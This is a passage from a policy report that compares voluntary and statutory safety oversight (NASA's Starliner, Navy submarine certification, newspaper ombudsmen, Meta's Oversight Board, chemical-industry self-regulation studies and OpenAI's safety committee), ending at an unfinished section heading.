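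Yet the cautious side won the most important argument. NASA brought Starliner back empty in September 2024, and the astronauts came home on a SpaceX capsule the following March. During Starliner's descent another thruster failed, in a different part of the spacecraft, and one more failure could have killed a crew. Although NASA's wish for two suppliers had encouraged it to accept too much risk before launch, having two made it much easier to refuse Starliner, because SpaceX could bring the astronauts home. In the inequality, this lowered D, the loss from honouring an objection.

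Outsiders learnt little about the quarrel while it was happening. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026) reported that NASA did not classify the flight as a mishap at the time, although the costs eventually reached about 100 times the $2 million threshold for its most serious category. That category requires an independent investigation. NASA did not start its investigation until February 2025, and the team finished nine months later. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, an outside group that Congress created after a fire killed three astronauts in 1967, discussed the omission in December 2025, but it can only advise NASA. Charlie Precourt, a panel member and former astronaut, said that a prompt classification would have made it much clearer who had the authority to decide how the crew came home.

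The findings warrant some caution because they rely on people's memories of heated meetings, and NASA removed parts of the document, some at Boeing's request. Jared Isaacman, the administrator who released it, was criticising decisions made under his predecessors and had flown twice on SpaceX's rival capsule. Still, the Columbia board had warned about the same problems with dissent and schedule pressure more than 20 years earlier.

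### Which of the Navy's advantages mattered

The Navy had several advantages that a company lacks. It earned no profit from sending a submarine to sea early, and its rival, the Soviet navy, could not take its customers if one was late. The Navy was also the only buyer for its submarines, so a shipyard that disliked its standards could not sell them to anyone else. The people who would drown in an accident were its own sailors, and its annual training included a recording of a submarine's hull collapsing. In the inequality, D was modest, and f, the share of the harm that the organisation would bear, was close to one.

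These advantages cannot explain the whole difference, because NASA had most of them too. It made no profit from the shuttle, its own astronauts faced the danger, and everyone who worked there knew about Challenger. But it had promised politicians and foreign partners a space station on a tight schedule, and its budget depended on looking successful. Every launch delay was also public, while few people outside the Navy notice when a submarine leaves the yard a month late.

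The Navy's internal rules probably mattered as well. NASA's safety staff often had to prove that something was dangerous, while SUBSAFE certified nothing without evidence that it was safe. The Navy also kept more of its own expertise. Bowman wanted the government to be a demanding customer with the technical knowledge to check its contractors, and NASA had given up much of that knowledge on the shuttle and again on Starliner. A company could copy both practices without waiting for a regulator. But delays did the Navy little harm, and a company would find that much harder to copy, particularly if, like an AI developer, it had investors and competitors to worry about.

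### Whether Congress amounts to a regulator

One objection is that the Navy in effect had a regulator, since it answers to Congress and to a chain of command headed by the president. Congress can demand testimony, cut budgets, block promotions and change the law. It investigated the loss of Thresher, and its protection of Rickover looks rather like a regulator's defense of a safety officer.

But Congress does not inspect welds or license submarines, and it learns of most problems only if somebody tells it. The chain of command is even less like an external regulator, because it includes the leaders who may want a submarine at sea. It let Scorpion sail without a certificate. NASA also had oversight from Congress and its own chain of command. In October 2003, Sherwood Boehlert, who chaired the House Science Committee, noted in *Rep. Boehert Opening Statement at Hearing on NASA’s Organizational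 and Management Challenges* that earlier reviews had made similar recommendations about independent safety staff. Yet Congress had let NASA leave the funding problem alone for more than a decade, which suggests that political oversight is not enough.

The objection is much stronger when applied to the private shipyards. They do earn profits, and the Navy acts as their external regulator as well as their customer. It decides which companies may do SUBSAFE work, stations its own supervisors with them, audits their records and can refuse to certify what they build. The government part of the system is therefore the only part without something like a regulator.

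Congress also put the powers of Naval Reactors into law, which the Navy could not have done alone. NASA's technical authority rested on an internal directive that a new administrator could replace in about a year. A Navy secretary who wanted to abolish the director's eight-year term would have to persuade Congress to change the statute.

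## Independent bodies that newspapers, Meta and Google set up by choice

Congress protected the Navy's reactor chief by statute. A private company that wants an independent critic can only bind itself, by signing a contract, paying into a trust or making a public promise. Several newspapers, Meta and Google did this although no law required it. Most of the critics they appointed judged material that was already public, which is easier than the job of a safety function that has to delay something. But like an internal safety function, they had to criticise the company that paid them.

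### How newspapers protected their ombudsmen

A news ombudsman, or public editor, investigates readers' complaints about a newspaper and publishes the findings, usually in the paper itself. According to Pew Research Center, the Louisville Courier-Journal is widely credited with appointing the first in the United States, in 1967. Nearly 50 newspapers had one by 1980 (Poynter, 2021).

The Washington Post created its ombudsman position in about 1970. It later hired ombudsmen on fixed contracts that guaranteed their independence, UPI (2013) reported. The arrangement was tested in 1981, when the Post discovered that Janet Cooke had invented her Pulitzer-winning story about an eight-year-old heroin addict. Bill Green, the ombudsman, wrote a long account of how editors had missed the warning signs, and the Post printed it.

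The New York Times resisted appointing a public editor until 2003, when its reporter Jayson Blair turned out to have made up details in several articles. The two most senior editors resigned, and their successors agreed to create the post. For *The Public Editor's Club at The New York Times*, Robinson (2017) interviewed all six people who held the job. Daniel Okrent, the first, had insisted on a single term that the paper could not renew, so that readers would not suspect him of flattering the Times to keep his job. At the paper, only a copy editor he had approved could read his column before it was printed. The Times could fire him, but he thought it would be too embarrassed to do so. Clark Hoyt, the third, said he reported to nobody and that the paper could dismiss him only for doing no work or for breaking its ethics guidelines.

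These terms did not spare the public editors from pressure. Barney Calame, the second public editor, examined how a star reporter had investigated webcam pornography involving minors, while colleagues hoped the story would win a Pulitzer Prize. By Calame's account, the executive editor singled him out in emails and in an interview with another paper's media commentator, and Calame's first column was a little too lenient. When Calame learnt that the reporter had paid the young man at the centre of the story $2,000, he wrote about the affair in detail. He could return to the subject because his editors could not take it away from him.

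### Why the Post and the Times ended the posts

The Washington Post's contract with its last ombudsman, Patrick Pexton, protected him while he held the job but did not require the paper to replace him. When the two-year contract ran out on 28 February 2013, the paper did not hire another ombudsman. It announced a "reader representative" instead, an employee who would report to Fred Hiatt, the editor of the editorial page. iMediaEthics' *Wash Post's New Readers Rep?* quotes Hiatt as asking whether a weekly column really answered readers' complaints. He denied that money was the only reason for the change. Edward Schumacher-Matos, the ombudsman at the broadcaster NPR, thought the new role sounded like a customer relations job. The first reader representative left within a year, according to Strupp's *Washington Post Reader Representative Departs, Replacement Unclear*. Pexton called the decision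 not to bring back the ombudsman a mistake, according to Media Matters' *Washington Post Will Fill Vacant Reader Rep Role, But Not Revive Ombudsman* (2014).

The New York Times ended its public editor role more abruptly. On 31 May 2017 its publisher, Arthur Sulzberger, announced that the public editor, Liz Spayd, would leave that Friday, more than a year before her term was due to end (dates from TheWrap's *New York Times Spikes Public Editor Role, Liz Spayd to Exit Paper*, 2017). He argued in a memo that readers and social media followers now formed "a modern watchdog, more vigilant and forceful than one person could ever be" (Nieman Lab's *The New York Times is eliminating the position of public editor*, 2017).

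Online critics are numerous and quick, so he had a point, but they cannot walk into a newsroom and expect an answer. Margaret Sullivan, Spayd's predecessor, said the one thing an ombudsman could almost always do was get a real answer out of management. Cost may also have been a motive, since the Times was cutting jobs, though it had just gained 276,000 digital subscriptions in a single quarter. Okrent had heard from people inside the paper that the editors once wanted to abolish the post and Sulzberger refused, and that by 2016 they had swapped positions. If so, the post had survived for years because the publisher supported it, and nobody could stop him from abolishing it once he no longer did.

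Few news ombudsmen remain in the United States. The Columbia Journalism Review found in 2017 that NPR was the only major national outlet that still had one, although their number was growing elsewhere. By 2021 only a couple of American newspapers employed one. *Ombudsmen in decline*, in Gateway Journalism Review, gives an older count of 75 regular members for the international association of news ombudsmen.

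### What Meta's Oversight Board can decide

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, gave its Oversight Board much more formal protection. The board, which took its first cases in 2020, reviews the company's decisions about what users may post. Meta pays for the board through an irrevocable trust, so the company cannot take the money back after a ruling it dislikes. Meta put in $130 million at the start and in 2024 promised at least $30 million a year for three years, according to Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026). The trustees may remove a member for breaching the code of conduct, but not for how that member decided a case.

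Meta must comply with the Board's rulings to restore or remove a post unless doing so would break the law. The Board's advice on general policy is not binding, but Meta must reply to it within 60 days. MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* reports that the Board made more than 300 policy recommendations between 2020 and 2025 and that Meta implemented about 75% of them. That is about 225 changes, probably more than most corporate advisory boards achieve. But the percentage counts a minor clarification of the rules the same as a costly reform, so Meta could reach 75% while refusing the most important advice.

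The Board's best-known case shows both its influence and its dependence on Meta for information. Facebook had suspended Donald Trump indefinitely after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. That May the Board upheld the suspension but ruled that the company had to set its length, and Facebook then set it at two years. While considering the case, the Board sent Facebook 46 questions, and the company declined to answer seven.

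### What Meta did without asking the Board

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and relaxed its rules on hateful speech. These decisions affected far more posts than the Oversight Board had ever reviewed, but the Board could not block them because they were matters of general policy. In April the Board criticised Meta for announcing the changes hastily and asked it to examine their effects on human rights.

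Meta also controls much of the Board's future. In April 2026 Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported, citing unnamed sources, that Meta had cut the Board's funding significantly that year, had signalled further cuts for 2027 and 2028, and might pay nothing after that. Meta's referrals of cases and policy questions to the Board had also slowed. One option under discussion was for the trust to set up a new body to do similar work for other platforms.

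The following month the Board's co-chair, Paolo Carozza, announced in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that Meta would put new money into the trust to secure the Board's work through 2028. He gave no amount, but MediaPost, citing Reuters, put it at $13 million, less than half of the $30 million annual minimum that Meta had promised in 2024. The announcement did not settle what would happen from 2029. The expense seems unlikely to be the main problem, since $30 million is about 0.02% of Meta's 2024 revenue.

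### Google's nine-day council

On 26 March 2019 Google announced an outside council to advise it on AI ethics. Time reported that the council had eight members and that Google wanted their views on subjects such as facial recognition and biased algorithms. One person soon withdrew. According to Inquirer's *Google disbands artificial intelligence ethics board* (2019), Google employees campaigned against another, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, and the choice of a drone company executive revived worries about military uses of AI. On 4 April Google added a note to its original announcement, *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019), saying that the council could not work as intended and that Google was ending it.

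The council had given no advice, so the case is no evidence of how Google would have treated an objection. It does show that Google could abolish the council as easily as it had created it. Employees had no formal role, but they influenced the company more that week than the council did.

### The ethics board promised to DeepMind

Google had made a more ambitious promise five years earlier, when it bought the London AI company DeepMind in January 2014 and agreed to set up an ethics and safety board. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor, said in The Guardian's *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?* that, as far as he knew, Google's offer was not the best financially and DeepMind accepted it partly because of this promise.

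Three years after the sale, DeepMind still refused to name the board's members or say what they discussed. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive, had said in January 2016 that the company had convened the board and that so far its main purpose was to educate its members. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defended the slow start, arguing that a board concerned with distant risks should be set up well rather than quickly.

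*DeepMind and Google*, Hodson's investigation for the magazine 1843, gives the fullest account of the board's powers. A person familiar with the sale told him that the two companies had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which gave the board control of any artificial general intelligence (AGI) that DeepMind might create. AGI means a system at least as capable as a person at intellectual tasks. Another source said that all three founders sat on the board. On paper, this would be one of the strongest powers to stop work that any company has granted, but the claim about the agreement comes from one anonymous source, and DeepMind would not answer detailed questions about it.

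Even if the agreement was as strong as the source believed, it probably had two weaknesses. The board's control would begin only with AGI, which people define differently, so the board might have no say over the many products released before then. Also, Google owned the other party to the contract after the sale, so it is unclear who would have enforced the contract unless somebody outside the two companies also had the right to sue.

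In 2021 Hassabis told staff that DeepMind's negotiations for more autonomy had ended and that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review its research, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021). Google DeepMind now publishes a safety framework, but it is not publicly known whether the original agreement still has any force.

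The panel that reviewed DeepMind's work with British hospitals was much more open. Its members were unpaid and free to speak in public, and they included the editor of the medical journal The Lancet. In November 2018 Google announced that it would absorb DeepMind's health unit. The move ended the panel without anyone having to reject its advice, because the unit it reviewed no longer existed in the same form.

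### What the designs had in common

| Body | Money | Formal power | How the company could end it | What outsiders saw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Post ombudsman | Fixed contract | Could publish criticism | Let the contract expire | Regular columns |
| New York Times public editor | Fixed contract | Could publish criticism | Abolish the post | Columns and a blog |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Irrevocable trust | Binding rulings on posts, advice on policy | Stop adding to the trust | Rulings and Meta's replies |
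| Google's 2019 council | No known separate fund | Advice | Announce its closure | Its membership |
| DeepMind ethics board | Unknown | Reportedly, control of any AGI | Unknown | Very little |

Because the money was paid in advance, Okrent and the members of Meta's Board, once appointed, could make an unwelcome judgement without risking that year's pay. But if a fund needs topping up every few years, the company can withdraw each time. Meta could have avoided this with a permanent endowment. About $750 million, less than 0.5% of Meta's 2024 revenue, would provide $30 million a year indefinitely at an assumed return of 4% a year after inflation. However, Meta would then be stuck with the board even if it worked badly or was no longer useful. Meta would also continue to choose which policy questions to refer to the board.

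Publicity also helped, because it let outsiders see disputes. When Dean Baquet, then executive editor of the Times, attacked one of Spayd's columns in 2017, readers could compare his reply with what she had written. In the earlier inequality, q, the chance that an outsider would learn of the dispute, was therefore close to one. The DeepMind board had more formal power, but nobody outside could have known whether Google ignored it.

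The legal scholar Roberto Tallarita argues that a company's social promises are credible only when outsiders have both the power and a strong incentive to enforce them. He doubts that a contract alone can do this, because it cannot specify in advance how a board should balance business against social needs. None of these bodies had outsiders with that power and incentive. Readers could cancel a subscription and former ombudsmen could complain, but no one could make the Post or the Times appoint another in-house critic.

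### The case for voluntary bodies

The Post had an ombudsman for about 43 years, longer than many public agencies have lasted, and the Times's public editors wrote 14 years of criticism that the paper would otherwise have been unlikely to print. Several of the people who held these jobs clearly valued their freedom. Hoyt showed his drafts to the journalists he had written about and sometimes changed the wording, but he said he never changed a basic judgement.

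It is harder to establish what the criticism changed. Spayd told Robinson that she could not point to any really big change the public editors had brought about at the Times, though Baquet had sometimes conceded a point to her. The critics may also have made reporters more careful, but the mistakes this prevented would leave no record. Meta's record is easier to measure. The changes it made on the Board's advice are reasonable evidence that a company may accept a lot of criticism without a regulator when acting on it requires little sacrifice.

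### From judging content to delaying products

An ombudsman writes after the article has appeared, and the Oversight Board usually considers a post that Meta has already removed or left up. The cost of obeying, D in the inequality, is tiny when Meta only has to restore one post among billions. Its compliance with such rulings is therefore weak evidence of whether a company would obey a stop order that cost it $500 million. The Board's policy advice is a better comparison because it can affect the whole business, and Meta kept the final decision on whether to follow that advice.

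The closures may be more relevant to AI developers. The Times was profitable and still did not keep its public editor, who had no power to stop anything, so a committee that could delay a product would seem to be in more danger. But a good safety committee can also save its company from an expensive accident, which is a reason to keep it that the Times did not have for its public editor.

The Times also had a standards editor, an employee who raised ethical questions in news meetings before publication. This job resembled a safety function more closely than the public editor's did. When Calame became public editor, he thought the paper needed a standards editor first and that a public editor was a luxury to add afterwards. In the memo that abolished the public editor, Sulzberger said the paper would keep its standards team and invest more in it. That team could help the Times avoid mistakes,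 but its members worked for the editors whose decisions they questioned.

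## Self-regulation measured in chemical and air-pollution programmes

Environmental programmes offer a better test of self-regulation than the Times or Meta, which cannot be compared with an identical company that had no in-house critic. Hundreds of companies join these programmes, many others do not, and American law requires both groups to report their pollution. Economists have used these reports to compare what companies promised with what their plants released.

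### The chemical industry's code

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and that few people distinguished one chemical company from another. At the end of the 1980s the industry's main American trade association responded with Responsible Care, a set of codes that every member had to adopt. The codes listed more than 100 management practices in areas such as pollution, plant safety and emergency planning.

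The codes required certain practices but set no targets for results. A member had to keep reducing its waste, but it chose by how much, and a scheme to save office paper could in principle have counted. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association the results, signed by the chief executive. A member of the association's board described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members but had never expelled one for breaking the codes, partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors may punish each other.

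Outsiders found it hard to check on members. In 1992 a campaign group telephoned 192 plants in the programme with nine questions about policies they were supposed to make public. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that 58% responded and that 17% of those, or about 19 plants, answered every question.

### How members compared with non-members

King and Lenox (2000) studied 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. Only 130 of the companies took part in Responsible Care in 1990, rising to 160 by 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants. The emissions figures come from the Toxics Release Inventory, a public database run by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). King and Lenox weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds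 of rubbing alcohol. They estimated what a plant of a given size and type would normally release, and scored each company by how far its plants' emissions were above or below that level.

Members polluted more than non-members of similar size in the same line of business, and they improved their scores more slowly. The gap in improvement was statistically significant but small, at 0.045 points a year on a scale where the standard deviation between companies was 0.8. A second comparison used total emissions, still weighted for toxicity. After 1990, the annual rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and by less than two among members. Emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half over the decade, so someone looking only at the totals might have thought the code was working.

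King and Lenox blame the lack of sanctions, which they think caused adverse selection and moral hazard. In a voluntary programme, adverse selection means that the companies with the most to hide are especially keen to join, because membership makes them look like everyone else. Moral hazard means that companies make less effort once they are members, because nobody checks.

The evidence for adverse selection is weaker than it first appears. The trade association dates from 1872 and imposed the code on its existing members. Many of the dirty companies in the 1990 comparison therefore cannot have joined to hide behind the code. Later recruits were also dirtier than non-members, but King and Lenox found no rush of dirty companies to join. Large companies and those with well-known brands were more likely to belong, and they had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. Moral hazard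 fits the slow improvement better, although the figures do not measure how much effort companies made.

### The problem of selection bias

Members had chosen to join, so they probably differed from non-members in ways that also affected their pollution. This selection bias could make the code look less effective than it was if companies joined to get advice because they found it hard to clean up, or more effective if they joined to get credit for a clean-up they already planned.

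King and Lenox tried to deal with this by comparing each company with itself over time, as Ellul and Yerramilli did with banks. The gap in relative improvement was then no longer significant. But this method can detect an effect only from companies that joined or left during the period, and few did. They therefore described members' slower improvement as weakly supported, and were more confident that members had not improved faster. The gap in total emissions remained significant under this method, though growth in members' output could explain part of it.

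In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger doubted some of King and Lenox's data as well as their method. King and Lenox had estimated plant size in earlier years partly from a production ratio that companies reported to the EPA. Plants whose output had fallen by 20% should have reported 0.8, but some might have written 8 or 80.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger needed something that affected whether a company belonged to the programme but not how much a particular plant polluted, so they used the characteristics of the company's other plants. If local pressure over a plant in New Jersey makes membership worthwhile for Dow Chemical, for example, Dow's plant in Louisiana also enters the programme, for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. Its pollution is then a fairer measure of what membership does. The method would fail if companies applied at one plant what they had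 learnt at another, so the researchers ran statistical tests for this.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's working paper covers 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. In a simple comparison, members' air pollution per employee, weighted for toxicity, fell by 11.8% a year between 1990 and 2000, against 2.6% for non-members. But after correcting for selection and other differences, they found that members' plants did no better than comparable plants outside the programme. In some versions of the analysis, membership raised this measure of pollution by 7% to 9%, enough to cancel about a year of the industry's normal progress. The published version, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), uses a larger sample of 3,278 plants. According to Li and colleagues, it also found that joining made companies' environmental performance worse.

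### Adding outside auditors

The trade association announced in 2002 that members would need certification from independent auditors. King says in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that a federal report credited his and Lenox's research with directly helping to improve the programme. The association had another reason to act, because the law now covered most of what its codes did. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) reports that government rules covered 75% of the original Responsible Care activities by 2002, up from 13% in 1988.

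Certification became compulsory in 2005, and every member had to complete its first audit by the end of 2007. The auditors check that a company has a system for setting goals and reviewing its progress, but they do not set limits on what it may emit.

Vidovic and colleagues compared the change in members' emissions after 2005 with the change at other chemical plants over the same years. This removes constant differences between the two groups, but members' emissions may already have been following a different trend. In a preliminary draft from December 2013, they found that certification had no significant effect. But in May 2014 Li and colleagues, two of whom also worked on that study, cited it as evidence that members had cut pollution by more after certification. These accounts conflict, so it is unclear whether the auditors reduced emissions.

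Responsible Care may have done better on accidents. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran counted work-related accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital. According to Li and colleagues, the pair's 2013 study found that joining the programme led to fewer accidents between 1988 and 2001. Li and colleagues ran a similar analysis for 1995 to 2010 and found no significant benefit. The results may differ because the early members gained most, or because the rest of the industry caught up. Li and colleagues also found, in a sample of 1,460 plants, that certification made no significant difference to accidents.

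If both sets of results are right, a code without sanctions helped to prevent accidents but did not reduce pollution. The inequality in the first section would predict this. An explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its workers, so the company's share of the harm, f, is large, whereas most of the harm from toxic emissions falls on the neighbours. Non-members also wanted to avoid explosions, so the code must have added something, perhaps practical advice from more experienced companies. A safety officer can probably rely on such a code when warning of a danger to the company itself, but less so when the danger is mainly to other people.

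### Inspections and promises under the Clean Air Act

Comparing Responsible Care members with non-members cannot show how much difference a regulator makes, because both faced the same environmental laws. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) addressed that question with data on American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. It examined when plants that promise to regulate themselves do so.

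In this case, plants made the promise by using the EPA's Audit Policy, which reduces or waives the punitive part of a fine for companies that find, report and correct their own violations. A plant that used the policy in effect committed to looking for its own violations. It could easily make that commitment for show, by reporting one minor violation and continuing to neglect the rest.

Plants were more likely to keep their commitments to regulate themselves when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, but less likely when they had made those commitments under an explicit threat of sanctions. Short and Toffel explain this by saying that many managers have some wish to obey the law for its own sake. Regular inspection supports that wish, while a manager who signs up to escape punishment may see the promise as a way to be left alone and lose interest once the threat has passed.

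Selection may explain the finding on threats, because plants that volunteer without being threatened may already have better managers. It is less likely to explain the finding on surveillance, because regulators tend to inspect the plants they suspect most, which would normally make heavily inspected plants look worse.

Plants with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to keep their promises. *The Benefit of Self-Regulation Policies*, in strategy+business, reports a similar pattern in an earlier study by Toffel and Short, in which self-policing helped companies with good records but was unlikely to help those with a history of violations. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but "cannot replace traditional deterrence-based enforcement".

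This suggests that, for a safety function, a regulator's inspections may matter as much as its fines. Inspections raise q in the inequality and give the safety officer regular chances to bring up a problem before it becomes a scandal. A company that sets up a safety committee only to end a confrontation with the authorities may be less committed to it, so the authorities would have particular reason to keep checking.

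### Voluntary programmes that seem to have worked

Some voluntary programmes have a better record. ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, requires outside audits. According to Vidovic and colleagues, the two most systematic studies of it, by Potoski and Prakash in 2005 and Toffel in 2006, both found that certified plants reduced their pollution more than others did. King and others (2005) found no link between certification and lower emissions. The two favourable findings make it harder to argue that only the state can discipline a company, but the standard still relies on an outside sanction of sorts, because an auditor can refuse a certificate that customers want.

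Researchers disagree even more about the 33/50 Program, in which the EPA asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by a third and then by half. Several studies found that the program reduced releases. Others, including one by Gamper-Rabindran in 2006 and two by Vidovic and Khanna, found little or no effect. Total releases of the chemicals fell, but many companies might have cut them without the program.

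Governments can also reward companies for taking part. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) describe Mexico's Clean Industry Program, in which a company that obtains a certificate can in effect delay inspections and possible fines. This gives managers a reason to join, but it means fewer of the inspections that Short and Toffel found helpful. King argues that effective programmes use pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation to discipline their members, and that the more successful ones often have third parties check compliance. King and Lenox, citing Rees, suggest that the threat of a regulator may explain the success of the nuclear industry's INPO.

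### Applying the results to a safety function

These studies measure how plants performed, not how independent their staff were. If a member's emissions stayed high, the researchers could not tell whether its environmental manager had objected and been overruled or had never objected. The studies are better evidence about company promises in general, including a promise to listen to safety staff. Responsible Care asked members for procedures and specialist staff but left the results to each company, much as a rule requiring a safety committee does.

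In one respect, a company has more reason to keep its own promise than to follow an industry code. Chemical firms shared a reputation, so much of the damage from one careless member could fall on its rivals. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, notes that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails. A well-known company that breaks its own published rule will take more of the blame itself, if anyone finds out.

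King and Lenox could do their study because the law required plants to publish their emissions every year, and they doubted that a similar study would be possible in many other industries. There is no public register of overruled safety officers. A company could count its own stop orders and overrides, but a low number of overrides might mean either that management listened or that the safety staff had stopped objecting.

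Rare catastrophes are even harder to study. Suppose that each chemical company had a one in 1,000 chance of a disaster in any year, and that Responsible Care halved it. From 1990 to 1996 its members provided about 1,000 company-years of experience. The chance of seeing no disasters in that time would be 37% without the code and 61% with it, so seven years without a disaster would be very weak evidence that the code worked. A dozen AI developers would take more than 80 years to accumulate as much experience.

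## OpenAI's safety committee and its agreement with two attorneys general

Frontier AI developers are too few for the kind of statistics that economists gathered on chemical plants, so the evidence has to come from individual companies. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has the most eventful record. A committee of its directors can stop the release of a model, and since October 2025 that power has rested partly on agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Neither official licenses or inspects AI systems. They had a say because OpenAI began as a charity, and state attorneys general supervise charities.

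### How the committee came about

OpenAI once relied on an internal panel, the Deployment Safety Board, to review models before release. Rosie Campbell, a former employee, described a lapse in that system in 2026, when a California court heard a lawsuit against OpenAI by Elon Musk, who co-founded it. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that a version of GPT-4 reached users in India before the board reviewed it. Campbell did not think that model was very dangerous, but she wanted the company to form reliable habits before its technology became more powerful. When OpenAI's lawyers questioned her, she also said that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI took safety more seriously than Musk's AI company, xAI.

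The nonprofit's board used a much stronger power in November 2023, when it dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who took part in the decision, testified that he had been thinking about his concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year. Former directors told the court in video depositions that they had raised concerns about safety processes, Courthouse News reported. Altman returned five days after his dismissal, following employee protests (Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*). The staff had in effect overruled the board, whatever part safety played in its decision.

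OpenAI's promise of resources for safety research also proved unreliable. In July 2023 it promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new Superalignment team, which was to work out how people could control AI systems more capable than themselves. The team's two leaders resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Jan Leike, one of the two leaders, wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. Other teams have since taken over some of the research, according to trial testimony reported by Lopatto and Field (2026).

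Later that month the board created the Safety and Security Committee. Altman was one of the directors who led it, so he helped judge the safety of products he also wanted to sell. He left the committee that September, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. When The Independent published *Who is Zico Kolter?* in November 2025, the committee had four members, all OpenAI directors, including Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run US Cyber Command.

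### Why two attorneys general could set conditions

OpenAI wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. This would make it easier to raise capital. OpenAI first proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), it changed this plan after pressure from Attorneys General Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a charity, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity.

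Attorneys general Jennings and Bonta agreed not to object to the new structure once OpenAI had accepted their conditions. For a few months they had leverage like a licensing authority's. But they gave their consent only once, whereas a nuclear regulator can withhold permission again the next time a plant needs to restart.

### The committee's powers

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), a contract with OpenAI's nonprofit, confirms the safety committee's formal authority to require safety measures, up to halting a model's release, even where the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The new company also had to sign a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over its actions on safety and security.

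Kolter told the Associated Press that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. The nonprofit's board had granted those powers in a September 2024 resolution and could have withdrawn them just as easily. Now OpenAI must give Bonta advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority. The same clause states that the committee "will continue to have" the power to halt releases, so a court might have to decide whether the board could remove that power after giving notice.

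Directors of the new company must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' interests, when they decide questions of safety and security. The mission, to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, does not always favour caution. OpenAI's leaders have argued that spreading AI widely makes the world safer, so a director could support a risky release in good faith. OpenAI has not published the contract or the 2024 resolution, so outsiders cannot tell which decisions count as "safety and security".

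The nonprofit has its own financial reason to avoid a long delay, which could reduce the money it has to give away. It expects to fund its charitable work from its stake in the company, which Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups that opposed the restructuring, estimates is worth close to $200 billion. The coalition also noted that OpenAI planned to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner, which would make stopping a release more expensive. The cost of delay, D in the earlier inequality, is probably higher for OpenAI than for any other company this report has discussed.

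### Members, information and staff

The committee belongs to the nonprofit's board, and its chair may not sit on the company's board. Within a year of the restructuring, the nonprofit had to have at least one more director who was off the company's board. The nonprofit also appoints the company's directors and can remove them. But in early September 2026 nine of the nonprofit's ten directors, including Altman, sat on both boards, so this power was not the strong outside control it would be if the boards consisted of different people. The coalition counted six of the ten as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market.

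The California agreement does not give committee members fixed terms or protect them from removal. A board that Altman sits on could therefore replace a stubborn member, although doing so soon after an unwelcome decision would look bad. When the coalition wrote in September, OpenAI had not yet named the second director who would serve only the nonprofit. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the board and the committee later that month, and he would fill that role if he stays off the company's board. He has said publicly that OpenAI is not doing enough about safety, so at least one member seems willing to criticise it.

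Kolter may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and he receives whatever information its directors receive. But he will learn of an engineer's concern this way only if management tells the directors about it. Caputo had pointed out the same weakness in 2024.

Another clause could solve this by requiring the company to give the nonprofit, free of charge, the staff, models and research access it reasonably needs. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. With the board's support, the committee could presumably use this clause to get its own analysts and let them question engineers. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the groups in the coalition, said in 2025 that he was cautiously optimistic about Kolter's committee, particularly if it could hire staff.

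Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employed anyone to oversee the company, although it had hired people to make grants. Around 200 people work on safety at OpenAI, according to Lopatto and Field, but they are the company's employees. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about research staff, so he may not have meant to describe the committee. Still, the committee's members are part-time and seem to rely on the company's staff to tell them what the company is doing wrong.

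### Who can enforce the agreements

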